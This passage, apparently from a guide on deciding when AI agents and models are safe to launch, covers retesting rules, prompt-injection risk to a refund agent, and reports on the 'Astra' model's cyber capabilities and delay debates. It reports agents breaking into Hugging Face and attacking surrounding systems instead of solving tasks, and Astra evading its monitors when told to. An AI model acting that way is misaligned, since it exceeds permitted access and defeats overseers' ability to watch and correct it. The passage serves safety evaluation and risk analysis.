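The VentureBeat surveys found that some companies let an agent's changes go live on test results alone. There are good arguments for this. A program applies the same criteria every time, whereas a human reviewer can get tired or bored. Human approval also takes time, which matters if the change blocks an attack that criminals are already using. And a manager who approves 40 changes a day without reading them delays those changes while making them hardly any safer.

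A program that decides launches can check only what somebody thought to measure. If its scoring rule is wrong, it will approve the same kind of bad change every time. Automation also makes it easy to resubmit, and if engineers or coding agents can do so freely, the program will eventually approve bad versions. It also can't accept responsibility for the harm they cause.

The shop could automate refusals more widely than approvals. If a change fails a hard block, the shop has little reason to wait for a meeting before stopping it. Automatic approval makes sense for small changes, such as rewording the agent's greeting, that the shop can quickly reverse and that stay within limits a person has already accepted. Raising the refund limit changes how much harm the shop accepts, so a person should decide whether to do it.

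### What requires a new test

A launch decision covers a particular pipeline, and the shop should decide in advance which changes will reopen it:

| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| new model or model version | everything, with new adaptive attacks developed against that model |
| edited instructions | ordinary complaints, known attacks and some held-back variants |
| new tool, or a new description of an old one | hostile text in the tool's output and description, and combinations with other tools |
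| wider permissions | every limit, the expected loss, and adaptive attacks with a budget that matches the larger prize |
| new memory or data source | attacks through that source, including ones that take effect later |
| newly published attack | the attack and several variants, even though the agent hasn't changed |
| different customers or products | a fresh random sample of complaints |

Changing the software around a model can matter more than changing the model, though teams tend to take a new model more seriously. In a larger set of Bousetouane's tests, a mid-sized model made errors in 49.8% of turns with weak instructions, tools and guardrails, but in only 0.5% when all of these were stronger. A stronger model with the weak versions still made errors in 49.0% of turns. The tests again used the vendor's traps. Because several things changed at once, the results can't show which improvement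 mattered most.

A new product built on an existing model also needs its own evidence. In September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card because it had built always-on agents, called dots, on the model.

When the agent fails in use, the shop should save the complete log and the configuration record before anybody fixes anything. Testers can then reproduce the failure in the sandbox, turn it into a permanent test fixture and write variants, including some that the engineers don't see. They should also search past logs for similar failures that nobody noticed.

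OpenAI did something like this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the break-in happened to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without their production safeguards. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat that behaviour, though it might act differently given a similar opportunity in a less familiar setting.

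Failures in use are also evidence about the original test. If the shop expected at most 1% of hostile emails to succeed and nine of the first 300 do, the forecast was almost certainly too low, because an agent with a 1% rate would fail nine or more times less than half a percent of the time. The shop should fix the nine failures and tighten the agent's permissions until the shop understands what the test missed.

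### Capability with the safeguards off

AI laboratories have to decide whether to release models that could cause much more harm than a refund agent. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some internal work, isolated its test environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. OpenAI treated missing evidence as a reason for caution, and by September it had concluded that the model was Critical.

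A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

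OpenAI released Astra on 3 September anyway. The framework allows the company to release a model with a Critical rating, but requires it to add safeguards during development and before release until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The case for release therefore depended on different evidence about how the model behaves with its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters, monitoring that can stop a task, and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

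OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. This weakens one of the safeguards in the argument for release. OpenAI responded that Astra was also less likely to break safety rules in the first place. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this weakness, but the "sufficiently minimize" standard sets no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the monitoring would have had to be to stop the launch.

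The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested what these models can do without their safeguards. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

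The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which shows that it can do this reliably under the test conditions. A model with a success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, so the success rate could be lower against a company whose security staff are watching.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. They therefore don't show that any ChatGPT user can break into a company for $168. The results still shouldn't be dismissed, because they show the harm possible if somebody gets around the safeguards or steals the model.

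For a shop that builds its agent on such a model, capability mainly affects how much harm a hijacking could do. The Zero Energy results don't measure how likely a hostile email is to fool the agent, but an agent that can break into networks is more dangerous if fooled than one that can't. The shop therefore has a stronger reason to give it access only to the refund tool and the order records.

### The cost of delay

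In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Unlike the release pause, which depends on better filters, the training delay has a minimum length, so it could end without any particular improvement.

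Delaying a launch harms the people the new system would have helped, and they are harder to identify than the victims of a bad launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described losing a parent to a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying a model that is good at finding software flaws also keeps it from people who would use it to repair those flaws. Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

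Others think the current delays are much too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This disagreement is mostly about how quickly researchers can learn to make very powerful AI safe, which no launch test can settle.

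The shop can estimate whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose its agent has passed a demanding test but still has a 3% chance of being unfit, and an unfit agent would lose $365,000 in its first year. Another month of testing would catch 90% of unfit agents, so it would save about $9,900 on average (0.03 × 0.9 × $365,000). The delay is worthwhile if it means forgoing only $5,000 in staff time that the agent would have saved that month. If refunds were capped at $100, the same test would save only about $99, and the shop should launch.

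These figures assume that nobody would notice the losses for a year. They also leave out the cost of extra delays for fit agents that fail the second test, but that would be about $500 on average and doesn't change either decision.

The shop can also launch with the cap and keep testing in the sandbox before raising it, which can be better than waiting. A laboratory that releases a model through its own service can similarly restrict access at first. But a laboratory that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so it has the strongest reason to finish testing before release.
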